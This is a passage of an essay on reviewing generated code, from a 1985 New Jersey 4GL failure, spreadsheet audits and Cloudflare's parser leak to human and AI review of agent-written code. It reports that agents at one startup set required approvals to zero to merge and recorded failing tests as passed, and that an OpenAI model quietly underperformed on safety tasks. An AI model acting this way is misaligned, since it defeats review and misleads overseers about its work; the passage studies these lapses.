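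Singel's testimony helps explain how a test could go well and still mislead. In at least one run, the testers put through nearly as many transactions as the division expected in real use. But Ideal turned out to be much more sensitive to the number of terminals than to the number of transactions, which Singel called unusual. Suppose an office expects 3,000 transactions a minute from 1,000 terminals, or three from each. Testers can produce the same 3,000 with 150 terminals if each sends 20 a minute. That would be a reasonable test for many systems, but it would not show how Ideal would perform with 1,000 terminals.

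The system still needed checking. Testers ran a load test before installation, but they used about 15 percent of the planned terminals and estimated the load from the rest. A full test would have needed some 850 more operators or a program that imitated them. Reading the source would not have helped, because an Ideal program's text does not show how much of the computer's capacity each extra terminal will use. Several researchers had measured slow 4GL programs in the 1980s, but mostly with one program running at a time.

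Price Waterhouse put the first part of the system, for licensing, into use on 4 January 1985. Four days later it wrote to the state proposing other ways to introduce the system in case of trouble. It installed the rest in stages until 24 June.

ADR's part is harder to establish. Joseph Farrelly, its director of research and development, testified that from September 1984 ADR advised Price Waterhouse to write the busiest programs in COBOL. Singel denied that his firm had received any such advice apart from the remark about terminals. ADR first put its advice in writing on 19 February 1985, in a letter to the state data centre, not to Price Waterhouse. Farrelly also said that at a meeting in December, ADR had declined to promise that Ideal could handle the full volume. That was more cautious than ADR's marketing, which, according to INPUT, had publicly called Ideal "a functional replacement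 for COBOL".

### Who was responsible and who paid

Under the contract, Price Waterhouse had to deliver a working system, so load testing was primarily its job. The data centre supplied the equipment, the software tools and technical help. Kline managed the project for the state, and he or his representative signed off each phase. Donald Bianco, who had run the data centre until 1983, agreed at the hearing that Kline, a lawyer, lacked the technical background for installing such a system.

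The state had originally planned a slower project, with the data centre managing the work over four years and hiring outside help where necessary. In 1983 the state gave the project to the Division of Motor Vehicles instead, and Price Waterhouse got a contract for up to $6.5 million without competitive bidding. Meybohm's staff were the people best able to judge the response times, but they could now only run benchmarks, attend tests and advise, not decide what to do about the results. This resulted from the contract rather than the 4GL, and could have happened with COBOL too.

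ADR treated Price Waterhouse as the state's representative. Farrelly said he had learned mainly from the hearings that Kline was considered the project manager. Kline asked to respond to the day's testimony, but the committee postponed his response until its next session.

By October 1985 the state had paid almost $5.5 million and was withholding another $1.4 million. Price Waterhouse accepted responsibility for correcting the system and had about 20 people rewriting programs. The state was paying $160,000 a month in overtime. It could have charged the firm a penalty of $50,000 a month, but Kline said that getting the system to work came first. The Asbury Park Press reported that repairs might take up to a year. A year of overtime would cost $1.92 million, more than the state was withholding, though the state could still try to recover that money.

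Other people suffered harms that appeared in no contract. Joseph Bocchini, the committee's chairman and a municipal prosecutor, said that courts were dismissing cases because driving records arrived too late. The New Jersey State Commission of Investigation published its *Report on the Price Waterhouse computer contract* (1986) the following June.

### Why a partial rewrite made sense

Price Waterhouse did not plan to replace all the Ideal programs. Singel said that about six of 100 overnight programs might use 90 percent of the machine's time. He wanted to find the program that took ten hours and make it run in two.

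If the team made all six of those programs five times faster, they would take 18 percent of the original running time instead of 90. With the other 94 unchanged, the whole night's work would take 28 percent as long as before. Speeding up those 94 by the same factor would save only another 8 percent of the original time and require many times as much rewriting. Singel preferred to leave small programs in Ideal, where they were easier to change.

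This supports ADR's claim that Ideal suited most of the system. It also means that a fairly small amount of checking, aimed at the few busiest programs, could have prevented much of the overnight delay. However, it is difficult to identify those programs early enough.

INPUT doubted that rewriting the system in COBOL would fix the slow replies at the terminals, and suspected the database's design more than the language. Later evidence counts slightly against this view. New Jersey MVC, the state's motor vehicle agency, later described its main system as over fifteen years old, written primarily in COBOL and using Datacom, the same ADR database product as the 1985 system. If this system descended from the 1985 one, as seems likely, the database product alone had not made it unworkable, although computers had also become much faster.

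Slowness does not explain everything that went wrong. INPUT also mentions renewal notices sent to the wrong drivers and police cars registered to the wrong towns. Registrations had come out correctly in the 1984 tests, so these errors may have come from programs that were not yet finished, the old data, or mistakes in entering new data.

The New Jersey case shows that an organisation can test a generated system, receive several warnings and install it anyway, but it does not show how often this happened. Farrelly said that Ideal had more than 600 customers. Legislators hold hearings only about systems that fail, so we cannot tell from the testimony whether New Jersey was the only customer to have a disaster or one of fifty.

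### Systems built by their users

New Jersey had professional testers, but the way of working that the consultant James Martin promoted in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982) often involved none. Companies wanted far more programs than their data processing departments could write, and Martin argued that users could produce many of them themselves with 4GLs, report generators and similar tools.

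In *Caution: User-Developed Systems Can Be Dangerous to Your Organization*, Gordon Davis (1982) argued that users who build their own systems lose a second opinion. When an analyst designs a system for someone else, the two have to agree on what it should do, and the analyst's questions may expose a gap or a contradiction. Users working alone may also know little about testing. A user whose customer list leaves out ZIP code 02134, for example, has no analyst whose questions might expose the omission.

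Alavi and Weiss (1985), in *Managing the Risks Associated with End-User Computing*, described the risks at each stage of an application's life. Users might solve the wrong problem, choose an unsuitable tool, test too little or leave no documentation for their successors. Companies could counter these risks with training, reviews and standards, but each control takes some of the time users had saved.

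Davis, like Alavi and Weiss, warned that checks could disappear and explained how, but none of them measured how many user-built systems contained errors. The best evidence on that comes from spreadsheets, the most widespread kind of user-built system.

A spreadsheet is only loosely a 4GL. Its users write formulas without having to set the order of calculation, code loops or open files. But each formula still specifies how to compute a value, and there is usually no separate generated program to read. Results from spreadsheets are therefore better evidence about people who build their own systems than about 4GL products.

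### What auditors found in spreadsheets

Spreadsheet errors are easy to make and hard to see. Suppose a manager lists the costs of ten departments in rows 2 to 11 and adds them up with

`=SUM(B2:B11)`

Later the company opens another department, and the manager enters its costs in row 12. The formula still returns a plausible total, but it is too low.

Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, collected audits of spreadsheets in real use in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, which he first published in 1998 and later updated. They include work by British tax inspectors, by the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, and by the consultancy Mercer:

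| Auditors | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tax inspectors, 1992 | 273 | 11% | Those that led to more tax |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | Those that put results out by at least 5% |
| KPMG, 1998 | 22 | 91% | Major errors |
| Mercer, 2004 | 30 | 100% | All errors found |

The tax inspectors counted only errors that made the taxpayer pay too little, so their low figure does not mean that taxpayers made better spreadsheets. The four audits defined errors so differently that a pooled average means little. Across all four, about 29 percent of the spreadsheets had errors, but without the tax inspectors' sample the figure is 95 percent.

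The samples were not random either. Clients usually pay consultants to audit large spreadsheets on which a lot of money depends, and a large spreadsheet has more places for a mistake. In one audit that Panko cites, of a single spreadsheet with 3,856 cells, the auditors found errors in 1.2 percent of the cells. At a rate of 1 percent, and if errors occur independently, the chance that a spreadsheet with *n* formulas contains at least one is

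1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 10 percent for 10 formulas, 63 percent for 100 and more than 99.9 percent for 1,000. People who get 99 formulas out of 100 right will still make errors in most of their large spreadsheets, so the high figures in the table can arise without unusual carelessness.

The audits found serious errors in spreadsheets that their owners were using for real decisions, so whatever checking the owners did had missed them. This is better evidence than a single failure such as New Jersey's, because the auditors also examined spreadsheets that had caused no known trouble. The audits do not show that a check had disappeared, however, because clerks with calculators and paper ledgers also made mistakes, and nobody had audited their work in the same way.

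### How many errors a reader finds

Panko (1999) also tested inspection in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*. He planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 information systems students to find them, first alone and then in groups of three, using a procedure adapted from Michael Fagan's inspections. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors and groups found 83 percent.

On average, a person working alone missed about three of the eight errors, and a group of three missed between one and two. That gain is worthwhile, but three readers who each had an independent 63 percent chance of noticing any given error would together catch 95 percent of them (1 − 0.37³ = 0.95). The groups fell well short of this, presumably because some errors were hard for everybody and escaped all three readers. Adding more readers of the same kind would therefore help less and less.

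The students also had advantages over an office worker, since they knew they were looking for errors, had time set aside to do it and had no spreadsheet of their own to defend. But they did not know the business behind the figures, and an experienced manager might have recognised an implausible result at once. The experiment still suggests that a user who checks a finished spreadsheet alone will miss a good share of its errors.

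### A generated parser at Cloudflare

In February 2017 a faulty program at Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for millions of sites, was inserting pieces of its servers' memory into some of those pages. The leaked data included private messages and the tokens that keep people logged in. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, noticed and reported the leak. John Graham-Cumming (2017) of Cloudflare explained the cause in *Incident report on memory leak caused by Cloudflare parser bug*.

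The company used a parser to recognise the parts of each page. Its engineers wrote a grammar, a description of what the text may look like, and a generator called Ragel turned this into C. The generated code moved through a block of text in memory, called a buffer, and checked for the end like this:

`if ( ++p == pe ) goto _test_eof;`

Here p is the current position and pe is the position just after the last character. The line moves p forward by one, and the parser stops if p has reached pe. In a buffer whose characters occupy positions 0 to 99, pe is 100, so the parser stops when p moves from 99 to 100.

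The failure occurred when a page ended in the middle of a broken tag, such as `<script type=`. The parser was already at position 100 when it entered the grammar's error-handling code, which should have used the `fhold` command to move p back by one before resuming. The engineers had left that command out, so the parser moved p from 100 to 101. Because 101 did not equal 100, the parser continued into memory that belonged to something else.

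Graham-Cumming attributed the bug to Cloudflare's use of Ragel and not to Ragel itself, which had translated the grammar faithfully. But he also pointed out that a check for "greater than or equal to" in the generated code would have caught the overrun caused by the engineers' mistake.

The bug would have been easier to find in the Ragel grammar than in the generated C. In the grammar, the branch for tags that ended properly contained `fhold` and the error branch next to it did not, so a reviewer who knew Ragel could have asked why they differed. A careful reader of the C might have objected to the `==`, since many C programmers prefer `>=` in such places as a precaution. But the line is correct as long as p never starts at or beyond the end. To discover that it could, the reader would have had to follow the rare path for broken tags through a long series of jumps between numbered states.

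Even a thorough test of the finished system might have missed the bug, because it had been in the parser for years without leaking anything. Then Cloudflare began to introduce a new parser alongside the old one. The new parser did not have the bug, but it changed how the servers handled their buffers, which let the old code run past the end of a buffer. Anyone who had approved the generated code earlier would have had no obvious reason to recheck it, since neither the code nor the grammar had changed.

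At the peak of the leak, about one request in 3.3 million may have exposed memory. An engineer loading pages by hand would almost certainly have missed it. Automated tests could have done better by giving the old parser thousands of pages cut off at random points and using a tool to detect any read beyond the buffer. After the incident, Cloudflare's security team began testing the company's older software with large numbers of random inputs.

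## Errors and human review in AI-written code

An AI model usually writes source code in an ordinary language such as Python or C, so people can read it if they have the time. The main obstacle to reviewing it is now the amount of code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to a Chinese financial news item, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). This figure measures the amount of code rather than its value, although TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls it a gain in productivity.

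Much of this growth was recent. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had reported eight times the 2024 amount for the second quarter. Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits until the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Claude Code is an agent, meaning it can edit files, run tests and correct its own mistakes with little supervision.

Anthropic (2026) also reports that the number of changes it merged, or accepted into its shared code, rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be closer to a peak than an average. According to Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the company's chart shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and 30,401 on the busiest day.

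### Reading 2,250 lines a day

Suppose an engineer wrote 50 lines a day in 2024. Forty-five times as much is 2,250 lines. At Michael Fagan's pace for code (125 statements an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting), and with each line counted as a statement, inspecting one day's work would take:

| | 50 lines | 2,250 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, each person | 24 minutes | 18 hours |
| Meeting, each person | 20 minutes | 15 hours |
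| Team of four, in total | 2.9 hours | 132 hours |

In 2024, inspecting everything this engineer wrote would have taken a company about three hours of staff time a day. It would now take 16 or 17 full-time inspectors for each engineer.

Few companies hold such inspections any more. More often one colleague reads the change alone, which at Fagan's pace would take 18 hours. Finishing in two hours would mean reading 1,125 lines an hour, which is nine times Fagan's pace and faster than the quickest inspections Motorola reported. The people in those inspections were probably reading models instead of code.

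The 50 lines are an assumption, and some of the new code is surely tests, settings and scripts that nobody needs to study. But even if only a tenth of the 2,250 lines needed careful reading, it would take one person almost two hours a day. Anthropic ran into this limit. Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that once most developers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review code.

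### Errors in AI-written code

More code means more errors unless the error rate falls in proportion. If the engineer in the example left one error in every 1,000 lines, 50 lines a day would produce an error about once every 20 working days. At 2,250 lines a day, the same rate would produce more than two errors a day. An AI model that made only a tenth as many errors per line would still produce one every four or five days.

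Measured error rates show no fall that large, at least for older models. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), by Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, compared more than 500,000 pieces of Python and Java. The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk security flaws, while the human code had more problems that make maintenance difficult. The models it tested are now well out of date, so the paper is weak evidence about the code that agents write in late 2026.

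AI tools may also make later checking harder. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the AI code editor Cursor sped up open-source projects briefly but made their code more complex for longer. Even when complex code is correct, reviewers have more to understand each time it changes.

Companies that sell tools for measuring programmers' work have published more dramatic figures. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data that one of them, Faros AI, collected from 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, code churn, a measure of how much code people rewrite or delete, rose by 861 percent. Some of that rewriting presumably corrected errors, but people also throw code away more readily when it took little effort to produce. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang, a developer of the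 machine learning library PyTorch, describes doing this cheerfully, since the time had been spent understanding the problem rather than typing.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues ran for the AI evaluator METR. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the model's output, and they accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown probably no longer holds. More worryingly, the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster, so people's impressions of how much checking a tool saves them are poor evidence.

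### What happens to agents' pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other people can read and discuss before somebody merges it. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, records these discussions publicly, so researchers can count how often people take part.

Many of them use a dataset called AIDev. Its most studied part holds 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for fairly popular projects. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's Codex wrote about 65 percent of them and Claude Code only 459. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted who reviewed these pull requests. For some of the projects, they could also compare agents' pull requests with those that people had written:

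| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Review by AI agents only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| A person took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the first column, a person took part in reviewing only about one in six of the agents' pull requests. Within the same projects, people took part about equally often in reviewing agent-written and human-written code, so the low overall figure is due more to which projects the agents worked on than to how maintainers treated the agents' code.

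When people did comment on agents' pull requests in the shared projects, 26 percent of their comments were commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix a failing check, compared with under 2 percent on pull requests written by people. Duma and colleagues counted nearly everything else as human review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so their figures overstate how much careful reading took place.

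These figures may also understate human review, because the developer who started the agent may have read the code before submitting it. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests had no reader except the developer who started the agent, while 21.5 percent of human ones had no reader except their author. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

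Agarwal and colleagues also found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for pull requests written by people. The drop suggests that developers merged agents' work unread while the tools were new, then began to treat it like other code.

Other researchers got very different numbers because they counted differently. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also starts from AIDev, but covers only closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. Only 11 percent of these 11,048 pull requests had no comment from a person, whereas Duma and colleagues found no human reviewer in 84 percent of theirs.

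*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 61 percent of the merged pull requests that established contributors prepared with AI had no human comment, compared with 15 percent for established contributors working without AI. For outside contributors using AI, the figure was 87 percent, and their changes waited only about four hours on average. This is odd, since maintainers have most reason to check strangers' work and usually give it more feedback. The outsiders may have sent mostly small corrections that needed no discussion.

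*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests go through faster than human ones, and small changes may also explain this. But when Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), examined 278,790 review conversations, they found that reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds when the code came from an AI model.

All of these counts miss agents that nobody has identified. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines files that set up servers and networks, and counts 27,842 pull requests by undisclosed agents and 10,779 by disclosed ones. Maintainers merged 87.4 percent of the undisclosed pull requests and 76.3 percent of the disclosed ones. Within the same project, undisclosed agents had a merge rate 4 percentage points below that of humans, and disclosed agents had one 10 points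 below. Maintainers may read code more sceptically when they know an agent wrote it, or contributors may disclose agents mainly on changes that are harder to get right.

### Reviewers who get used to agents

A project can review more of its agents' pull requests while each reviewer looks less closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

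| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Agents' pull requests did not get smaller over this period, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell. The median wait for a review of an agent's pull request rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had a growing backlog and got into the habit of approving.

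That is plausible, but the agents also improved during 2025, and reviewers should approve better code more often. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation. They point to the fall in comments, arguing that reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would still have inspected its code as thoroughly as before. But better code gives reviewers less to comment on, so we would expect fewer comments even if they inspected it just as thoroughly. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant known errors in agents' pull requests and see whether experienced reviewers miss more of them.

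### Approvals that an agent submitted

An approval on GitHub shows which account approved a change, but not who read it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how little an approval can mean at Bashi AI, a London startup with a technical lead (Manji) and two engineers. The company was preparing for an audit of how it protects clients' confidential documents, so it required that someone other than the author approve every change to its main code, and that the tests pass first.

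From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges covered by the rule complied with it. On 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change also showed signs of being an agent's work, so the author and reviewer recorded as two people may both have been programs. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

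Agents had also bypassed the rule in late September, when one of their scripts set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. On 1 October, another script recorded four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth was merged before any test had started.

Manji asked the two engineers how they reviewed code that agents had built. One usually read a good part of each change "but not every line", and left most of the detailed reading to review agents. The other claimed to read more. Both thought reviewing helped most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automatic check. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody first correct a misleading figure. GitHub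 recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the correction.

Bashi AI is one small company, and its engineers were answering their own manager. But it had a written rule and was expecting auditors, so companies with neither may well know less about who reads their code. Since September 2026, GitHub's own AI reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires.

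### Why reviewers miss errors

Spinellis's essay *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (last updated in May 2026) draws on psychology to explain why people review AI-written code poorly. Programmers who change an unfamiliar program by hand have to understand it first, or their change will not work. When an agent makes the change and the tests pass, nothing forces the reviewer to understand it. Reviewers have to judge their own understanding, and people are bad at that. In one well-known experiment, students thought they could explain how devices such as a sewing machine or a can opener worked, but found that they could not when they tried.

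Spinellis also cites research on automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too much and check them too little. It leads to errors of commission, in which people accept a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not point it out.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to refuse orders from customers who are over their credit limit. The agent's code compares the limit with the unpaid balance but leaves out the new order. A reviewer who approves this makes an error of commission. If the program also fails when a customer has no credit limit on file, the reviewer has to notice that the code to handle that case is missing. A programmer writing the check by hand would probably have run into the empty field eventually, but the agent's version looks complete, and its tests cover only customers with limits.

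Agents can also underperform without any sign of it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety tasks without disclosing it.

Human mistakes often come with signs a reviewer can notice, such as a half-finished line or an odd name that a tired programmer may leave near the error. Spinellis points out that AI models produce plausible-looking text, so their faulty code looks much like their correct code. Glyph adds in *What Is Code Review For?* that reviewers adjust to their colleagues. They might check a beginner's tests with particular care, then relax once that person has learned. A model's mistakes do not match a programmer's level of experience in this way, so the reviewer has less idea where to look.

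Fatigue makes all of this worse. Glyph cites research suggesting that people cannot concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time, so 2,250 lines would take six sessions. Fagan's inspections caught most of the known errors in one program, so Glyph goes too far in concluding that teams should leave catching bugs entirely to tests and other automatic checks. But Fagan's inspectors read slowly, in groups, and only to find errors. A person approving an agent's work between other tasks has none of these advantages.

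### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The obvious remedy is to have AI models review the code. Anthropic runs an AI reviewer on nearly all its pull requests. Several agents look for bugs, check one another's findings and rank the bugs by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent.

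More review comments do not necessarily mean fewer bugs, so a better measure is whether the reviewer would have caught the bugs behind known failures. Clinton reports that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a real improvement, because the company's earlier checks had missed these bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through.

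AI reviewers have done less well on public projects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that maintainers merged 68 percent of those reviewed only by people and 45 percent of those reviewed only by AI. The merge rates do not show which reviewers found more errors, since a pull request that interests no human is likely to lapse whatever an AI model writes about it. But for 12 of the 13 AI reviewers in the study, on average less than 60 percent of the comments were worth acting on. Someone still has to read the rest, and people who see many false alarms start to ignore the real ones.

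AI reviewers also tend to focus more on style than on deeper problems, according to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite. They don't necessarily save their users from reading, either. At Bashi AI, one engineer checked the review agents' findings against real data before posting them. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors the agents missed.

Clinton argues that several narrowly focused reviewers are better than one because they "do not share biases and blindspots". Separate instructions probably do help, since an agent told to look only for security flaws will focus on them. But if all the agents run on the same model that wrote the code, they may well misread a request in the same way. Yang and colleagues could compare compilers by vote because unrelated compilers almost never made the same mistake. Clinton gives no figures on how often reviewers built on one model miss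 the same bug.

### What organisations require

Some teams still expect engineers to understand every line an agent writes. The team behind Claude Code does, at least for now, according to a report by O'Reilly. Whoever submits a pull request there is responsible for it, including any bugs that appear after release, and may not rely on colleagues to catch mistakes. The team wanted to stop junior engineers from overwhelming senior ones with untested AI-written code. Under this rule, the person who asked for the code has to check it. That person knows best what the code should do but is also the most inclined to believe that it works.

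Other parts of Anthropic have handed more of the review to AI. When the company announced its AI reviewer in March 2026, it left approval to humans. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a change from humans reviewing everything to reviewing only where their knowledge of the subject matters, while Claude handles style, bugs and tests. According to Clinton, the company now sorts its code by risk. Some code, especially critical or regulated code, always needs human approval. AI agents may approve changes to the rest, and people review a sample that favours the riskier changes. During a new AI reviewer's trial period, a human approves each of its comments, and staff test it by trying to get malicious changes past it.

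A company can estimate how often its AI reviewers go wrong by checking a sample of their approvals, but most of the individual mistakes will remain. If people check 2 percent of the automatic approvals at random, they will miss 98 percent of the bad ones. Checking riskier changes catches more mistakes only if the company can tell in advance which changes are risky. Clinton's figures cannot show whether the policy is safe, and they come from a company that sells the tools.

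Other companies have drawn the line in different places:

- *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, a post by the company Customer.io, describes a system that weighs a change's complexity, risk and quality, approves it if it falls within set limits, and otherwise passes it to a person.
- Cloudflare, whose faulty parser leaked private data in 2017, now runs up to seven specialised AI reviewers on each change. They approve clean code and block changes with serious problems.
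- Intercom approves 19 percent of its pull requests automatically. Clinton reports that it doubled its number of releases while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 percent. That is reassuring, but the approved changes were probably the easiest fifth.

Open-source projects have less control over who sends them code. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), their policies generally allow AI but require contributors to disclose its use, involve a human and take responsibility for the result. Many agents go undisclosed, so these policies must be hard to enforce.

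Some programmers put most of their effort into the tests. MacIver (2026) reviews the tests that Claude writes at least as thoroughly as the code and requires them to run every line, though one project has fallen somewhat short of that requirement. Reviewing tests is a sensible use of limited reading time, because a good test keeps working after the code changes. But a test can run a line without checking its result, as shown by the hundreds of bugs that Csmith found in well-tested compilers.

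A few programmers have stopped reading the code that AI writes for them. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a program that splits up computer commands so that an AI assistant can tell which ones its user has already allowed. If the program splits a command wrongly, the assistant may run something that nobody approved. Stannard rarely looks at the code, and once left an agent working on it for two and a half days. Instead, Stannard tests the program on thousands of sample commands with known right answers, which takes less than a minute, and every failure in use becomes another sample.

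Stannard gives three reasons why this works: the program has one narrow task, it takes little effort to check, and errors are noticed quickly. The US government used the same kind of checking for COBOL compilers. Its weakness in both uses is that it covers only the cases somebody has collected. Stannard adds that most software does not meet these conditions and that people should read most AI-written code. An application with user accounts, secrets and connections to other systems is much harder to check by example.

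### People who cannot read the code

Many people who now ask AI models for programs have never learned to write one. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to learn, among other things, whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work, but says it does not yet have full answers. Even if they can, people who cannot read the code can check it only by using it, and audits of spreadsheets found that many errors survive when people check their own work that way.

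Suppose the owner of a hairdressing salon has an agent build a booking website. The owner logs in, makes an appointment, cancels it, and finds that everything works. Each booking has its own web address, ending in a number such as 1041. If the program does not check who is asking, any customer can change the number to 1042 and read a stranger's name and telephone number. Normal use will not reveal this flaw, because it does not involve editing web addresses.

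A professional would know to test that one user can never read another's data, and Anthropic's own tests include this rule. An owner who knew the rule could ask an agent to test for it without being able to read code, so the owner's problem is mostly not knowing to ask. Gordon Davis's 1982 warning about users who work without an analyst applies here too.

An organisation can supply some of these checks for people who would not think of them. At Anthropic, when staff outside the technical teams submit an application, automatic prompts steer them towards hosting it on a company-run platform. Such a platform can handle logins and access to data for everyone, much as a 4GL handled the closing of files. The specialists who maintain the platform then take on the work of checking those parts. The salon owner has no such specialists and may first hear about the fault from a customer.

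## Whether AI models can be trusted as compilers are

Programmers stopped reading compiled code decades ago, and some now argue that they can stop reading AI-written code for the same reasons. The blog post *Read the code* (2026) quotes the developer Steve Troughton-Smith, who expects manual review to die out because "these agents are the new compilers, and prompting them is the new programming".

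Programmers can leave compiled code unread for five main reasons:

- The source fixes what the object code has to do.
- The same source gives the same object code every time.
- The compiler makes far fewer mistakes than the people who use it.
- When somebody finds a fault in the compiler, one correction removes it for every user.
- Programmers keep and maintain the source, and can throw the object code away.

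If an AI model falls short on one of these, people might still be able to skip reading its code, as long as something else does the same job.

### One request written twice

Suppose a shop wants to remove duplicate customers from a list. A programmer could write this in Python:

```
seen = set()
kept = []
for c in customers:
    if c.email not in seen:
        seen.add(c.email)
        kept.append(c)
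```

The program goes through the list and copies a customer to `kept` only if the email address has not come up before. Someone using an AI model could instead type:

`Remove the duplicate customers from this list.`

| Question | Answer in the program | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Which records belong to the same customer? | Those with the same email address | Open |
| Do capital letters in an address matter? | Yes | Open |
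| Which record stays? | The first in the list | Open |
| What happens to a phone number that only the removed record has? | The new list leaves it out | Open |
| What happens to customers with no email address? | Only the first stays | Open |
| Does the original list change? | No | Open |
| Which machine instructions does the computer run? | Open | Open |

The prompt leaves all seven questions to the model, while the program leaves only the last one to other software, and the answer to that question doesn't affect who is on the list.

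The answer written into the program can be wrong. If 40 customers never gave an email address, the program treats their blank addresses as duplicates, keeps one customer and drops the other 39. The programmer probably never thought about this, and even a perfect compiler would preserve the mistake. A good AI model might handle the blank addresses correctly and keep all 40 customers. The prompt can therefore produce a better list than the program, but somebody has to check the list to find out whether it did.

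Programming languages leave some questions open too. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that returns n + 1 into Python, and all three gave the obvious translation. If n + 1 is too large for C's ordinary integer type, C leaves the result undefined, but Python returns the larger number. Trail of Bits calls this a change of meaning that the models missed. But by the definition Leroy used for CompCert, the translation is correct, because it matches the source wherever the source has a defined result.

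The post's better point is that the C code does not reveal what its author wanted. The author may have known that n would never be that large, or may have relied on what one particular compiler did. C programmers can at least look up what their language's standard leaves open, but no such list exists for English, so prompt writers have to think of the open questions themselves.

### Determinism and correctness

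Critics of the comparison often begin by pointing out that compilers are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. *Read the code* makes this point in reply to Troughton-Smith. *I still care about the code* (2025), a post by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, calls AI models "inferrers" because they don't turn a structured input into a repeatable output.

A model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable piece, so the same request should get the same answer, but in practice it often does not. tianpan.co (2026) reports a test in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

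Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers round large and small numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The server's load can therefore change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Engineers can prevent this by using the same order of addition for every batch size, but this slows the server somewhat.

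Even if every provider made its models deterministic, it would not be safe to leave the code unread, because a deterministic model could still drop the shop's 39 customers every time. Compilers can be consistently wrong too, as LLVM was when it mistranslated `(x == 0) || (x < -3)`.

An unpredictable translator can still be safe if something checks each of its outputs. In CompCert, the code that chooses registers has not been proved correct, but a checker that has been proved correct examines each result. If that code chose registers at random, many compilations would fail, but none would produce a wrong program.

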